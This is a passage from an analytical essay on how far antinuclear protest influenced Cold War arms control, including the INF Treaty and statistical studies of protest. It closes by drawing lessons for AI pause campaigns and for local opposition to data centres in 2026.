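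Kohl's government also faced plenty of foreign pressure. On 18 August the Soviet ambassador visited Genscher, who was on holiday in France, and warned him that the treaty was at risk. Genscher then won over several moderate Christian Democrats and, with their support, persuaded Kohl. Erich Honecker, the East German leader, was due in Bonn in September for a visit that most West Germans wanted, and the government knew that Moscow would not allow the visit if Kohl held out.

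The American position was ambiguous. In June Reagan had assured Kohl that the missiles were "off the table", and his officials repeated this all summer. But Geiger finds that American negotiators in Geneva privately made it obvious that they wanted West Germany to solve the problem for them.

This evidence supports Gassert's interpretation fairly well. Kohl had some room to manoeuvre abroad, because Washington officially supported him and the French and British governments had at first taken his side, but he had almost none at home. Genscher's party might have voted with the opposition, and the longer the argument lasted, the more the Christian Democrats would have looked like the last people in Europe who wanted nuclear missiles. Kohl later wrote that adopting Genscher's line may have averted a serious row in the coalition. In doing so, he accepted a row with his Bavarian allies, who accused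 him of breaking a promise and kept their ministers out of the cabinet for several weeks.

Public opinion clearly influenced a government here, but the peace movement was not necessarily responsible. By 1987 the movement was shrinking, and its Easter marches drew far fewer people than they had four or five years earlier. Activists hoped that Kohl's stubbornness would revive it. They were planning to blockade the Pershing IA depots that autumn, and Gassert thinks this prospect made Kohl and his party reconsider. Kohl gave way before the planned blockades, so it is unknown how many people would have joined them.

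Historians also disagree about what had changed the public's mind. Jeffrey Herf credits Gorbachev, and Wittner credits the movement. The polls support Herf on timing. Fear of the Soviet Union was still widespread in 1983, when the movement was at its largest, and collapsed after Gorbachev came to power, when the movement was in decline. It is hard to see how marches could have caused that collapse four years later.

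But the public disliked the missiles before Gorbachev came to power, and polls had found majorities against the deployment before it happened. In 1983 many West Germans disliked nuclear weapons but also feared Moscow, and that fear helped Kohl win. Gorbachev removed the fear, so it no longer offset the dislike. If this is right, the movement deserves some credit for the attitudes Kohl faced in 1987, and Gorbachev made them politically impossible to ignore.

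Kohl's concession mattered less to the treaty than to German politics. The missiles would have needed replacing by the early 1990s anyway. Moscow called them the main obstacle, but it had already conceded so much that it might have conceded this too. Still, Kohl's decision removed a real risk of delay when Reagan had little more than a year left in office.

### Taking away one cause at a time

The Nation's *The Peace Movement Won the INF Treaty*, written by an American activist, argues that "in some respects the peace movement owns this agreement". The best reason to believe this is that NATO would probably not have proposed the zero option in 1981 without an antinuclear public to satisfy. The offer then proved hard to withdraw in 1987.

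Several allied leaders would have liked to abandon the zero option. Margaret Thatcher thought the treaty would leave a gap in NATO's defences, but she told Kohl in March 1987 that Britain would support eliminating the longer-range missiles because the West had to keep its word. Genscher warned the allies that they "must not speak with two tongues" about zero. Thatcher accepted the second zero in May, a month before a general election, and Geiger thinks the election was the main reason. Protesters had helped persuade Western governments to offer zero when nobody expected Moscow to accept, and leaders who later regretted the offer were bound by it.

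Without that promise, Gorbachev might still have proposed eliminating the missiles himself, but NATO could more easily have responded by proposing equal numbers. The two sides would most likely have signed a treaty limiting both sides' missiles, at about the same time or somewhat later.

The activists did not see the treaty as their victory. The writer for The Nation spoke at a Green Party conference in Germany soon afterwards and expected the delegates to be pleased. Many were confused, because they had lost the fight over deployment in 1983 and did not recognise the zero option as their own work.

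If the protesters had stopped the deployment in 1983, Gorbachev would have inherited several hundred SS-20s and faced no Pershings. He might have cut the SS-20s anyway to save money or improve relations, much as he later withdrew troops from Eastern Europe without a treaty. But he would have had to ask his generals to give up a modern weapon for nothing in return, and they bitterly resisted giving up the Oka even though the treaty removed the Pershings. Meeting the movement's most famous demand would therefore have made its most famous success, the 1987 treaty, very unlikely.

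The treaty is even harder to imagine without Gorbachev. Chernenko had the same stagnant economy, Pershings and studies of nuclear battlefields as Gorbachev did. He even wrote to Reagan about eventually eliminating all nuclear arms, but he did not accept the zero option. Brooks and Wohlforth could reply that economic decline would eventually have forced any leader to retreat. That may be true, but a more cautious leader would probably have asked for equal numbers, kept the Oka and refused to let American inspectors into missile bases.

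Gorbachev and NATO's Pershing missiles were probably both necessary for any agreement in 1987. Protest probably was not, but it made the two sides considerably more likely to agree to eliminate their missiles rather than cap them at an equal number. People who credit NATO's firmness and people who credit the peace movement are therefore often explaining different features of the treaty.

### How the treaty ended

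The treaty lasted thirty-two years. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of violating it by developing a new medium-range missile. Kieninger dates the deployment of the missile, known in the West as the SSC-8, to 2017. In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, and it withdrew on 2 August 2019.

The Trump administration had another motive for leaving the treaty besides the Russian violation. Von Hippel writes that it was eager to match China's growing force of land-based missiles, which no treaty limited. Russia also had neighbours with missiles that the treaty barred it from building. By 2019 both countries therefore had strategic reasons to end a treaty that bound only the two of them.

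Hardly anyone marched to save the treaty. Gassert and colleagues describe a "short-lived outcry" and say that few Europeans seemed worried about a new nuclear threat. Public attention had shifted from missiles to climate change, wars in the Middle East and migration. Former officials defended the treaty, and The Nation called on activists to pressure governments as they had in the 1980s, but no comparable movement appeared.

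No mass movement defended New START either when it expired in February 2026. The lack of protest fits the public-pressure account, since governments that let a treaty lapse faced almost no political consequences. But it is weak evidence for that account, because the rise of China and Russia's war in Ukraine had given both governments other reasons to stop cooperating. Protesters also had a less concrete target than in 1983, when the missiles had delivery dates and known bases in five countries, and people could gather at the gates. The end of a treaty removes a limit, and any new missiles that result may not appear for years.

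## What the cases share, and what statistical studies of protest found

Antinuclear publics had some influence in all eight cases, but they seldom got what they asked for. The table sorts governments' responses into rhetoric, talks, terms, ratification, and forces or their use, and lists only those that mattered in each case.

| Case | Public demand | What governments did | Strongest rival explanation | How much protest mattered |
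|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium (1958) and Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | An end to nuclear tests | Talks: opened in 1958. Terms: a ban on all but underground tests. Ratification: 80 votes to 19. Forces: the signatories moved their tests underground | The American lead in weapons design; fear of Chinese and West German bombs | A lot in 1958, less in 1963 |
| Non-use since 1945 | No further use of the bomb | Use: none in war | Deterrence and prudence | Some, mostly through opinion abroad |
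| ABM Treaty (1972) | No missile bases near people's homes | Terms: two sites each, later one. Forces: a single American site, soon closed | Safeguard's technical weakness | A lot, through Congress |
| Britain, West Germany and New Zealand | Give up nuclear weapons, or refuse an ally's | Forces: only New Zealand agreed, by barring nuclear ships | Lange's own convictions | Decisive in New Zealand, little elsewhere |
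| American freeze | A halt to new weapons by both superpowers | Rhetoric: softer from 1982. Talks: somewhat earlier. Forces: fewer MX missiles, but no freeze | Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons; pressure from allies | A moderate amount |
| Zero option and deployments (1981–83) | No new missiles in Europe | Terms: an American offer of zero. Forces: missiles reached four of the five host countries | The Pentagon wanted an offer Moscow would refuse | A lot for the offer, little for the deployment |
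| Reagan–Gorbachev statement (1985) | Less danger of nuclear war | Rhetoric: a shared sentence. Forces: no change | Reagan's convictions | Some, mainly on when Reagan first said it |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Missiles out of Europe | Terms: elimination. Forces: 2,692 missiles destroyed | Gorbachev and the Pershings | A moderate amount; it made zero likelier than equal limits |

Neither crowd size nor majority support explains these differences. The demonstrations of October 1983 were among the largest of the Cold War, but the missiles arrived a month later. Sentinel's opponents held meetings and small marches in a few suburbs, yet the government halted the programme within months. More than 70 per cent of West Germans agreed with the 1958 campaign, and about as many Americans favoured a freeze, but both campaigns failed.

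The eight cases also cannot show how often protest matters, since historians study them because protest was prominent. Kolb complains in *Protest and Opportunities* that scholars of social movements tend to study strong or successful ones and rarely examine failures in depth. The table includes some failures, but it leaves out agreements that governments reached without much protest, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which came between the two great waves of antinuclear protest. Arms control evidently does not require a mass movement, so we need to compare years with protest to years without it.

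### What counts as success for a movement

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson examined a sample of American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and distinguished two kinds of success. A group gains acceptance when the authorities start to treat it as a legitimate voice for its cause. It gains new advantages when the people it speaks for get some of what they wanted.

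A group can gain acceptance or new advantages without gaining both. The suburban opponents of Sentinel had no standing in arms control policy, but they got the missiles moved. The Democratic Party put the freeze campaign's proposal in its platform, but no administration adopted it, a result that Gamson would call co-optation. The New Zealand campaign gained both, and the West German campaign of 1958 gained very little of either.

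Early research on why some protest groups do better than others examined the groups themselves, including whether disruption works better than moderation and whether tight organisation helps. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, describes a later shift towards the political setting, including public opinion, allies and the structure of the state. Sociologists call the favourable features of that setting political opportunities. The idea is plausible, but so broad that almost any success can be attributed to some opportunity. After two decades of such studies, Kolb wrote, "we only know for sure that some political opportunities matter sometimes".

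Kolb thinks researchers should specify how a protest leads to a decision. He proposes five mechanisms: disruption, changes in public preferences, access to political office, the courts, and international politics. In the nuclear cases, public preferences and international politics mattered most. Dulles argued for a test moratorium in 1958 because he feared losing allies, and Reagan offered the zero option partly because Schmidt needed it. The courts mattered mainly when West German judges stopped the referendums.

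### Three models of influence

Marco Giugni, a political scientist at the University of Geneva, has done the best-known statistical work on whether peace protest changes policy. *Useless Protest?* (Giugni 2007) compares three models.

In the direct-effect model, protest changes policy on its own. In the indirect-effect model, protest first wins over politicians or the public, who then change policy. The joint-effect model requires protest to coincide with powerful allies, favourable public opinion or both. The indirect and joint models differ in timing. The effect is indirect if marches persuade voters this year and those voters pressure Congress next year, but joint if people march while Congress is already sympathetic and it acts because of both the marches and that sympathy.

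Giugni expected the joint-effect model to explain the results best, and he expected the peace movement to have the least influence on policy. A government has less freedom in foreign policy than at home because other countries constrain it, and it regards defence as a core interest. He therefore compared the peace movement with the environmental movement and the movement against nuclear power stations, whose demands he thought governments could meet more easily.

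He counted American protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of The New York Times from 1975 to 1995. He included demonstrations, blockades and violent actions but left out lobbying and public statements. His sample contained between 0 and 71 peace protests a year, with an average of about 15. Each protest counted once, so the Central Park rally of 1982 had the same weight as a small sit-in.

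Giugni measured policy by defence spending as a share of all federal spending. He compared the number of protests in one year with the percentage change in that share the following year, because Congress adopts budgets in advance. His measures of allies were the Democratic share of seats in Congress and the number of pro-peace statements by politicians. He measured public opinion by the percentage of Americans who told pollsters the country spent too much on defence.

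If the movement restrained spending, the coefficients in this table should be negative.

| Measured a year earlier | Coefficient for defence spending | Significant at the 10 per cent level? |
|---|---|---|
| Peace protest | +0.45 | Yes |
| Democratic seats | −0.25 | No |
| Pro-peace statements | +0.09 | No |
| Public says spending is too high | −0.33 | No |
| Protest × Democratic seats | +0.45 | Yes |
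| Protest × pro-peace statements | +0.32 | No |
| Protest × public opinion | +0.35 | No |
| Protest × seats × public opinion | +0.35 | No |
| Protest × statements × public opinion | +0.29 | No |

### What a coefficient of +0.45 means

Giugni's standardised coefficients measure both variables in standard deviations, or typical distances from the average. For peace protests, one standard deviation was about 19 events a year. A coefficient of +0.45 therefore means that when a year had 19 more protests than average, the change in defence's budget share the next year tended to be 0.45 standard deviations higher than usual. With only two variables, the coefficient is close to an ordinary correlation. Its square is about 0.2, so protest would account for roughly a fifth of the variation in spending changes.

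"Significant at the 10 per cent level" means that if protest and spending were unrelated, a coefficient at least this far from zero would turn up less than one time in ten. Researchers more often require one in twenty, which this result did not meet. Giugni's main tables contain about fifty coefficients, and about five of them would reach the 10 per cent level by chance even if none of the variables were related.

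Even if the relationship is real, marches probably did not make Congress spend more on defence. Reagan's build-up is a much better explanation. He announced large increases, people protested against them, and spending kept rising the following year because he had planned several years of growth. Giugni concludes only that he found no sign that protest restrained spending.

He did find that peace protest was followed by more pro-peace statements from politicians. The coefficient was also +0.45, this time in the direction the movement wanted. This fits Reagan's softer language after 1982. It also fits the sceptics' view, since the statements had no detectable effect on spending.

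The joint-effect results are no better for the peace movement. Giugni multiplied protest by his measures of allies and public opinion, on the theory that protest works best when those measures are high. For environmental protest, the product of all three had a strong positive association with national spending on the environment (+0.66). For protest against nuclear power, the product was associated with less nuclear energy production. For peace protest, every product had the opposite sign from the one the theory predicts.

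### Why the test was a weak one

Giugni had about twenty yearly observations, enough for only very simple analysis. Each regression relates one explanatory variable to one outcome and leaves out everything else, including who was president and how tense relations with Moscow were. Giugni acknowledges this but argues that the omissions make the movements look more effective, because adding other variables usually makes an apparent effect smaller.

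This defence does not work for peace protest. If Reagan's arrival raised both protest and spending, leaving him out of the regression could hide a restraining effect of protest. The coefficient would be positive even if the freeze campaign had slowed the growth in spending. A study could compare years in which presidents wanted similar increases but faced different amounts of protest, but it would need more data, because these twenty years include only one big build-up.

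Another problem with the test of joint effects is that it provides very little evidence about whether protest works better when Democrats are strong. The Democratic share of seats varied only between 47 and 66 per cent, while the number of protests varied between 0 and 71. Their product therefore rises and falls almost exactly as the protests do, which is presumably why both coefficients are +0.45.

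The choice of defence spending as the outcome matters most. Defence budgets pay for soldiers, ships and tanks as well as nuclear weapons, and defence's share of federal spending can fall because pensions grow. The opening of strategic arms talks, the zero option and the 1985 statement need not have changed the budget, and the INF Treaty saved little money. Even the cut in the MX programme would be hard to detect in total defence spending. Giugni admits that spending is an indirect measure of what the peace movement wanted. Kolb lists Giugni's earlier book, which used the same data, among studies that measured outcomes too narrowly and probably missed important ones.

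Giugni's study is therefore good evidence against the claim that American peace protest visibly reduced defence spending within a year, but very weak evidence about arms control.

### The same data by another method

In *The Policy Impact of Social Movements* (2009), Giugni and Yamasaki reanalysed Giugni's data for the United States, Italy and Switzerland using qualitative comparative analysis. The researcher marks each condition as present or absent in each case, lists the combinations that preceded the outcome, and then uses Boolean algebra to remove any condition that makes no difference. For example, if policy changed both with and without allies while everything else stayed the same, the researcher removes allies from the explanation. The method suits the joint-effect model because it identifies combinations of conditions instead of estimating a separate effect for each.

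Researchers examined thirty periods of unusually high or low protest, thirteen of which concerned peace movements. Military policy moved in the direction the movement wanted after only one of the six peaks in peace protest, but after five of the seven quiet periods.

The one successful peak, in Switzerland from 1989 to 1991, combined protest, favourable opinion and strong allies, as the joint-effect model predicts. But the Cold War also ended in those years. Two of the quiet periods that preceded a change were in the United States, in 1987–89 and 1992–93, when the Soviet threat was fading or gone. International tension again looks like the common cause, since it leads people to protest and keeps military budgets high.

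Whether the freeze years fit the joint-effect model depends on how researchers decide that a condition is present. Giugni and Yamasaki coded the United States in 1981–83 as having neither favourable opinion nor strong allies. Their measure of opinion was whether Americans thought defence spending was too high. Only 31 per cent did, but more than 70 per cent favoured a freeze. Democrats held 57 per cent of the seats in Congress by the article's own figures, but the cut-off for strong allies in effect required nearly two-thirds. With the freeze question and a lower cut-off, all three conditions would have been present without a fall in spending, which would have been evidence against the model.

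Giugni and Yamasaki conclude that protest alone was not enough to change policy in any of the three countries or policy areas. The Cold War cases support that conclusion more convincingly than their analysis does. The two studies share most of their data, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Newer research on domestic protest is better at separating cause from effect. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) used rainfall in April 1968 to estimate how the riots after Martin Luther King's murder affected that year's presidential vote. Rain keeps people indoors whatever their politics, so a difference in voting between wet and dry places probably comes from the riots.

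This approach is hard to apply to arms control. Wasow could compare many counties, but a country has only one policy on a treaty, and often only one chance to sign it. The closest equivalent would be to compare how members of Congress from rainy and dry districts voted on the freeze or the MX. That would still leave out decisions made in Moscow, and data on American marches can't test the influence that Evangelista attributes to foreign scientists there.

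### Knopf's test and his general findings

In a 1998 article, Knopf asked what affected American willingness to enter strategic arms talks, a question that suits arms control better. He analyzed several explanatory variables together and found that protest contributed.

Knopf's result suggests that people outside government can make a state want an arms control agreement. He was arguing against two common views of domestic politics. One treats it only as an obstacle that explains why arms control fails, a subject Miller explores in *Politics over Promise* as "domestic impediments". The other assumes that leaders act and the public merely reacts.

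Giugni's and Knopf's findings are compatible, because a government can negotiate and rearm at the same time. In 1982 Reagan opened talks on long-range weapons while his military budget grew. That year would count as a failure for the movement in Giugni's data, while Knopf would count the talks as a success.

Both can reasonably use willingness to talk as their measure, but it is a generous one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) notes that scholars often take negotiations as a sign of cooperation when states may be using them to compete. American officials who hoped that the zero option would fail were using them to compete. Knopf also has a personal stake in the question, which he acknowledges. He joined the freeze movement as a student and later worked as an intern organising opposition to the MX.

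Knopf concludes from his statistics and case studies that protest can put arms control on a government's agenda, either as a general demand to do something or as a specific proposal. Once serious negotiations begin, protesters have little influence on the details. They can matter again at ratification by helping a sympathetic president win over the Senate.

The cases strongly support Knopf's claim about agendas. Eisenhower gave priority to a test ban that he had not instinctively wanted, and Reagan negotiated earlier than he had intended. The evidence on ratification is much thinner. Even for the test ban, the obvious example, officials were predicting about 80 Senate votes before the public campaign got going.

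Knopf's claim about terms holds for the bargaining itself but understates how much a public can settle beforehand. Protesters had no influence on how many SS-20s the negotiators discussed in 1982 or how many inspections they wanted in 1963. But the ABM Treaty allowed so few sites partly because the Senate would not pay for more, and the INF Treaty eliminated missiles partly because NATO had promised its voters zero missiles. In both cases the public influenced what a government could offer or accept, and the diplomats worked within those limits.

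Knopf has since suggested an effect that would be even harder to measure. Protest forces officials to hold meetings, commission briefing papers and think about what nuclear weapons do. Leaders who have recently done so may behave more cautiously in a crisis. Knopf offers this as speculation, and it should be treated that way until someone finds a leader whose views changed like this. Reagan is a doubtful example, since he disliked nuclear weapons before the freeze campaign began.

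### Where protest had most effect

Protest mattered most when a government needed something from people who had reason to fear the public. Nixon needed senators to fund Safeguard, which their constituents did not want. Reagan needed bases from Schmidt, whose party was in revolt, and Kohl needed the votes of the Free Democrats in 1987. Adenauer had a secure majority in 1958 and needed nothing from his opponents. This is a version of the joint-effect model with a broader definition of an ally than Giugni's, which was based on the number of Democratic seats. Under the broader definition, even Dulles was an ally in 1958, although he had no sympathy for the peace movement.

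The stronger cases also tended to be those in which governments had little to lose by giving way. Eisenhower's scientists told him that the United States would be ahead when testing stopped. Safeguard would have protected very little, and NATO would lose nothing if Moscow refused the zero option. New Zealand, unlike Britain, had no bomb to give up. A realist could reasonably argue that strategy explains some of these cases, because the governments had weak strategic reasons for resisting. But the weakness of those reasons had not been enough to change policy before the public became involved. Johnson, for example, decided to deploy Sentinel against the advice of his science advisers.

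Where an agreement needed a Soviet signature, Western protest could affect what Washington offered but not whether Moscow accepted. Khrushchev refused a partial test ban three times before he accepted it, and Moscow accepted the zero option only under Gorbachev, more than five years after Washington proposed it. Soviet behaviour could also undo a movement's work at home, as the new Soviet nuclear tests did in 1961.

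These conditions overlap, and eight cases are too few to separate them with confidence. The freeze and the MX come closest to a controlled comparison, because the country, the president and the years were the same. A freeze was far more popular than any campaign against a single missile could be, but it required the consent of Reagan and the Soviet leadership. Congress could cut the MX on its own by withholding money, and it funded only fifty of the hundred missiles in Reagan's plan.

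## What the record implies for AI safety advocacy and pause campaigns

Campaigners on the dangers of advanced AI mostly ask for something closer to the nuclear freeze than to a cut in one missile. A pause campaign wants to halt development of the most capable AI systems, for a time or until stated conditions are met, and its supporters usually want every country to stop together. The Cold War record suggests that such a campaign could get governments talking and win some smaller restrictions, but gives much less reason to expect the pause itself.

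### The campaigns in late 2026

The best-known group is PauseAI, founded in 2023. *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), by Joseph Miller, the director of its British branch, describes the aim as a global pause, with an international agency to decide when developers may safely build more powerful systems. The American group Stop AI campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In October 2025 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

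Other groups have grown out of older movements. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion helped set up Pull the Plug in Britain, which wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops. In the United States, climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and labour unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that the group held walkouts in 50 cities and campuses on 20 October to demand a pause and new laws from Congress.

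AI safety protests are still small. Two people came to PauseAI UK's first protest in 2023. About 300 joined its march through London with Pull the Plug in February 2026. PauseAI's largest rally, on 21 November, drew around 1,000 (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). American turnouts have been lower. About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's San Francisco office during the October walkout. In November, more than 100 protested at the AI company Anthropic's stock market debut (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*). They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

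The freeze rally in Central Park was at least 500 times larger than any of these. But hardly anyone had heard of the freeze nineteen months before that rally, so current turnout is a poor guide to what might happen in 2028.

Support can also grow quickly. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days in September 2026. News had broken of AI agents hacking companies, and an Anthropic researcher had put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. This resembles the pattern David Meyer describes in the antinuclear waves, in which experts who are losing an argument on the inside turn to the public. However, signing up takes very little effort, and the rally two months later attracted only a small fraction of that number.

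Polls show wide support for a pause but little urgency, though the most useful ones are old. In spring 2023, YouGov found that between 58 and 61 per cent of American adults favoured a pause on some AI research, depending on the wording, and a replication found 51 per cent. That same year, fewer than one American in two hundred named AI as the country's most important political issue, whereas in 1959, 64 per cent named war, especially nuclear war. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because just as few people in 2023 named Medicare or Social Security, which politicians do not treat as minor issues. The 2023 polls also predate the alarm of September 2026.

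PauseAI UK's clearest results so far are in Parliament. More than 60 British politicians signed its open letter of August 2025, which accused Google DeepMind of failing to keep its safety commitments. The company had not given the AI Security Institute, a government testing body, access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but the only evidence for that is the timing. *One year of PauseAI UK* also reports that an MP, Iqbal Mohamed, tabled the group's proposed amendment to a cyber security bill. Only about 20 of the group's volunteers spent more than three hours a month organising.

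### Has protest held back profitable technologies before?

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has argued that widely useful technologies always spread in the end. The Ottoman Empire did without a printing press for centuries and Japan shut out most foreign trade, but both eventually gave way. If AI is similar, campaigning for a pause wastes effort that could go into making it safe.

Supporters of protest can reasonably answer that Japan held out for more than two hundred years, and that a pause of even a few years might give researchers time they badly need. Governments have also given up technologies of military or commercial value after protests. Sweden could have built a bomb by the late 1950s but abandoned its programme in 1968, when going ahead would have split the governing party. A movement in Kazakhstan forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned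 there for 1989. Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident of 2011 set off huge protests, though keeping the stations open would have earned their owners billions of euros.

But restraint happened in these cases, and that alone does not show how much protest contributed. The contribution of protest is the chance of restraint with it minus the chance without it. Suppose Sweden had a 60 per cent chance of giving up the bomb without protest and an 80 per cent chance with it. Protest then added only 20 percentage points, even though Sweden did give it up. The chance without protest may well have been high, because a small arsenal offered little protection and the government wanted the money for welfare.

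The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops is perhaps the closest parallel, because it beat large companies without a disaster to point to. In the 1980s hardly anyone in Europe cared about the subject. Then, in March 1996, the first GM crops arrived during the scare over mad cow disease, and the following February scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Mad cow disease and cloning had little to do with GM food, but both made people suspicious of tampering with nature. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain.

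Campaigners were ready to use the change of mood, though their protests were mostly small. From 1997 several governments, some with Green parties in office, imposed national bans. Supermarkets began to remove GM ingredients in 1998. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, which was enough to stop approvals across the European Union for years.

A campaign against AI has fewer of these advantages. A few European governments could block GM approvals for the whole EU, but they cannot stop an American company from training a model. Shoppers gained almost nothing from GM food, and supermarkets could drop it at little cost. AI companies give away much of their product and lose money on it while they build the next version, so a boycott would hardly hurt them. Parties in government also supported the campaign against GM food and New Zealand's antinuclear campaign, but PauseAI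 has yet to win one over.

Some critics think both comparisons mislead because governments see AI as more like the railways, which no country could do without. On this view, politicians will restrain AI only if scientists agree that it is deadly, as they agreed about the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, so campaigners should point politicians to the experts rather than to public anger. But the ban on those chemicals also followed a public campaign, and Reagan agreed to scrap a class of missiles even though his advisers thought nuclear weapons as vital as railways.

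### How far AI resembles the bomb

PauseAI's organising director, Irina Tavera, drew the nuclear parallel at the February march in London, saying, "We know that states, nations, can choose coordination over competition." The parallel is stronger on some points than on others.

Parents could find fallout in milk and in their children's teeth. AI incidents can alarm people too, as the sign-ups of September 2026 show, but hacking is far less serious than extinction. Many campaigners expect a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to frighten everyone without ending humanity. The test ban suggests that relying on one is risky, since the movement collapsed once the fallout was gone. After a bad hacking incident, a government could require better security, and much of the public might then stop worrying while companies kept building more capable systems.

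People may also rally against a different danger from the one that worries the organisers. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* gives roughly a one-in-three chance that some event within two years will make millions of people angry enough to support protests, and says the event is more likely to involve lost jobs or government surveillance than extinction. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, according to Transformer. Earlier experiments by the Existential Risk Observatory found that reading or watching news coverage of extinction risk increased support for a pause. These results show what people say shortly after seeing a message. Many Americans approved of the freeze when a pollster first described it to them, but their approval did not show how they would vote.

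Another difference is that private companies build AI, whereas governments owned the missiles. But the American and Chinese governments could each order their own companies to stop, so the hardest step would still be an agreement between two rivals. Private ownership does make it harder for people in third countries to apply pressure. NATO needed to base its Pershing missiles in West Germany, which gave West German voters leverage over Washington. *One year of PauseAI UK* argues that Britain matters because it has Google DeepMind's headquarters and large offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. But a company can move its researchers much more easily than NATO could have found another country to host the Pershings.

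Inspectors could verify missile cuts by counting SS-20s and watching the Soviet Union destroy them. AI software is easy to copy and hide, so supporters of a pause would count chips instead. Training the most capable systems takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and very few companies can make them, so governments could in principle track where they go. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. A limit that was strict enough one year might therefore be too loose the next, and AI could suddenly become much more capable when the limit ended.

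Campaigners should be cautious about promising easy verification. New data could upset estimates of what a given number of chips can do, as it upset the experts' 1958 figures for policing a test ban.

The biggest difference from the nuclear case may be that the public uses AI. Nobody outside the armed forces lost anything when the Pershing missiles were removed. Joseph Miller told Foot that people would give up less under a pause than under climate policy, because they could keep what they already have: "We are just asking not to develop the next generation of AI." This is a good answer to users, but not to investors, who have paid for the next generation. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that a network of political funds backed by technology investors and an OpenAI executive started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose those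 who do not. Arms manufacturers also lobbied, but their main customer was Congress, which could refuse to buy.

The campaigners are also short of time. They warn of dangers within a decade, and most Cold War agreements took years to negotiate even after both sides had agreed to talk.

| Outcome | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | Soviet offer, March 1958 | All three powers stop testing, autumn 1958 | About seven months |
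| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Talks open, October 1958 | Negotiators finish, July 1963 | Nearly five years |
| ABM Treaty | Talks open, November 1969 | Signature, May 1972 | Two and a half years |
| INF Treaty | Talks open, November 1981 | Signature, December 1987 | Six years |

The moratorium was by far the quickest because each government announced, without a treaty, that it would stop testing if the others did, and they left the details for later. This is probably the most useful precedent for anyone who wants a pause soon, but nothing bound the three governments, and testing resumed after less than three years. A country that leads in AI might see the same advantage in a pause that Eisenhower's scientists saw in stopping tests, but the country behind would have a good reason to refuse.

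### What a pause campaign could win

In PauseAI UK's sketch of how it might succeed, its protests keep doubling in size every seven months, an AI accident alarms the country, a million people march on Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations on a global pause. Growing from a rally of 1,000 to a million would take ten doublings, or nearly six years at that rate. Joseph Miller says nobody should take the seven-month figure as exact, and the accident is supposed to shorten the time needed.

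A commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* gave the growth a 50 per cent chance, the accident 10 per cent and the government's response 10 per cent, for a combined chance of 0.5 per cent. Miller objected that a government would be far more likely to act after an accident, and put the chance of an accident at 30 per cent. If we also assume an even chance that the government then responds, the combined chance rises to 7.5 per cent. Neither calculation includes the chance that Washington and Beijing would join in.

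Cold War protests helped to open talks more often than they helped to win any other concession. Huge marches do not reliably produce more than that, as the West German protests of October 1983 showed.

Anyone can understand "Pause AI" and "Freeze AI Now", which was also the main strength of Forsberg's slogan. But the freeze's allies in Congress kept the word and dropped much of the substance, which is evidence against Miller's view that having the demand in the group's name protects it from being watered down. Legislators could just as easily vote for a pause resolution that named no date, threshold or agency.

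Campaigners did better when they asked legislators for measures they could take on their own. For AI, that might mean access for government testers before release, or liability for harm, both of which PauseAI UK already supports. A campaign could ask for these much smaller measures alongside a pause, as long as it does not let politicians treat them as a substitute for one.

If the joint-effect model is roughly right, the 60 politicians who signed the letter to DeepMind may matter more than another few hundred marchers. Allies in government can be useful without being sympathetic, as Dulles showed in 1958. A minister who has no interest in superintelligence but fears losing seats over jobs or electricity prices could help in a similar way.

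### Data centres and missile sites

Local opposition to the large data centres that train and run AI systems resembles the campaign against Sentinel. Global Action Plan, an environmental group, coordinated several data centre protests across Britain on the weekend of the February march, and a sign at the San Francisco walkout read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion marched to Downing Street on 5 December partly over the growth and energy use of data centres. As with Sentinel, the issue brings in people who would never join a group worried about extinction, and the neighbours of every site have a representative they can lobby.

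Where a council can refuse planning permission, local opponents of a data centre may have more direct power than Sentinel's opponents did. But refusing one site is unlikely to stop the programme. The interceptors meant to protect Boston had to be near Boston, so the Army could satisfy its critics only by giving up city defence, whereas a company can usually train a model hundreds of miles from the people who object. Sentinel's neighbours also had national influence because Congress was paying for the system. Private investors pay for data centres, so the nearest equivalent to Congress's control over funding would be a national law on their size, power supply or chips.

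Data-centre opponents also have a different grievance from PauseAI's. A company could answer complaints about water with better cooling and still train the same model. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, told Transformer that people with a poor understanding of the problem would overwhelm a joint movement, and gave water use as an example of where the two sides disagree. But people living near Sentinel sites were not worried about the arms race either, and their complaints still made Congress listen to scientists who were. Data-centre opponents could help a pause campaign in the same way if legislators considered the case for a pause along with the local complaints.

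### Reassurance as an answer

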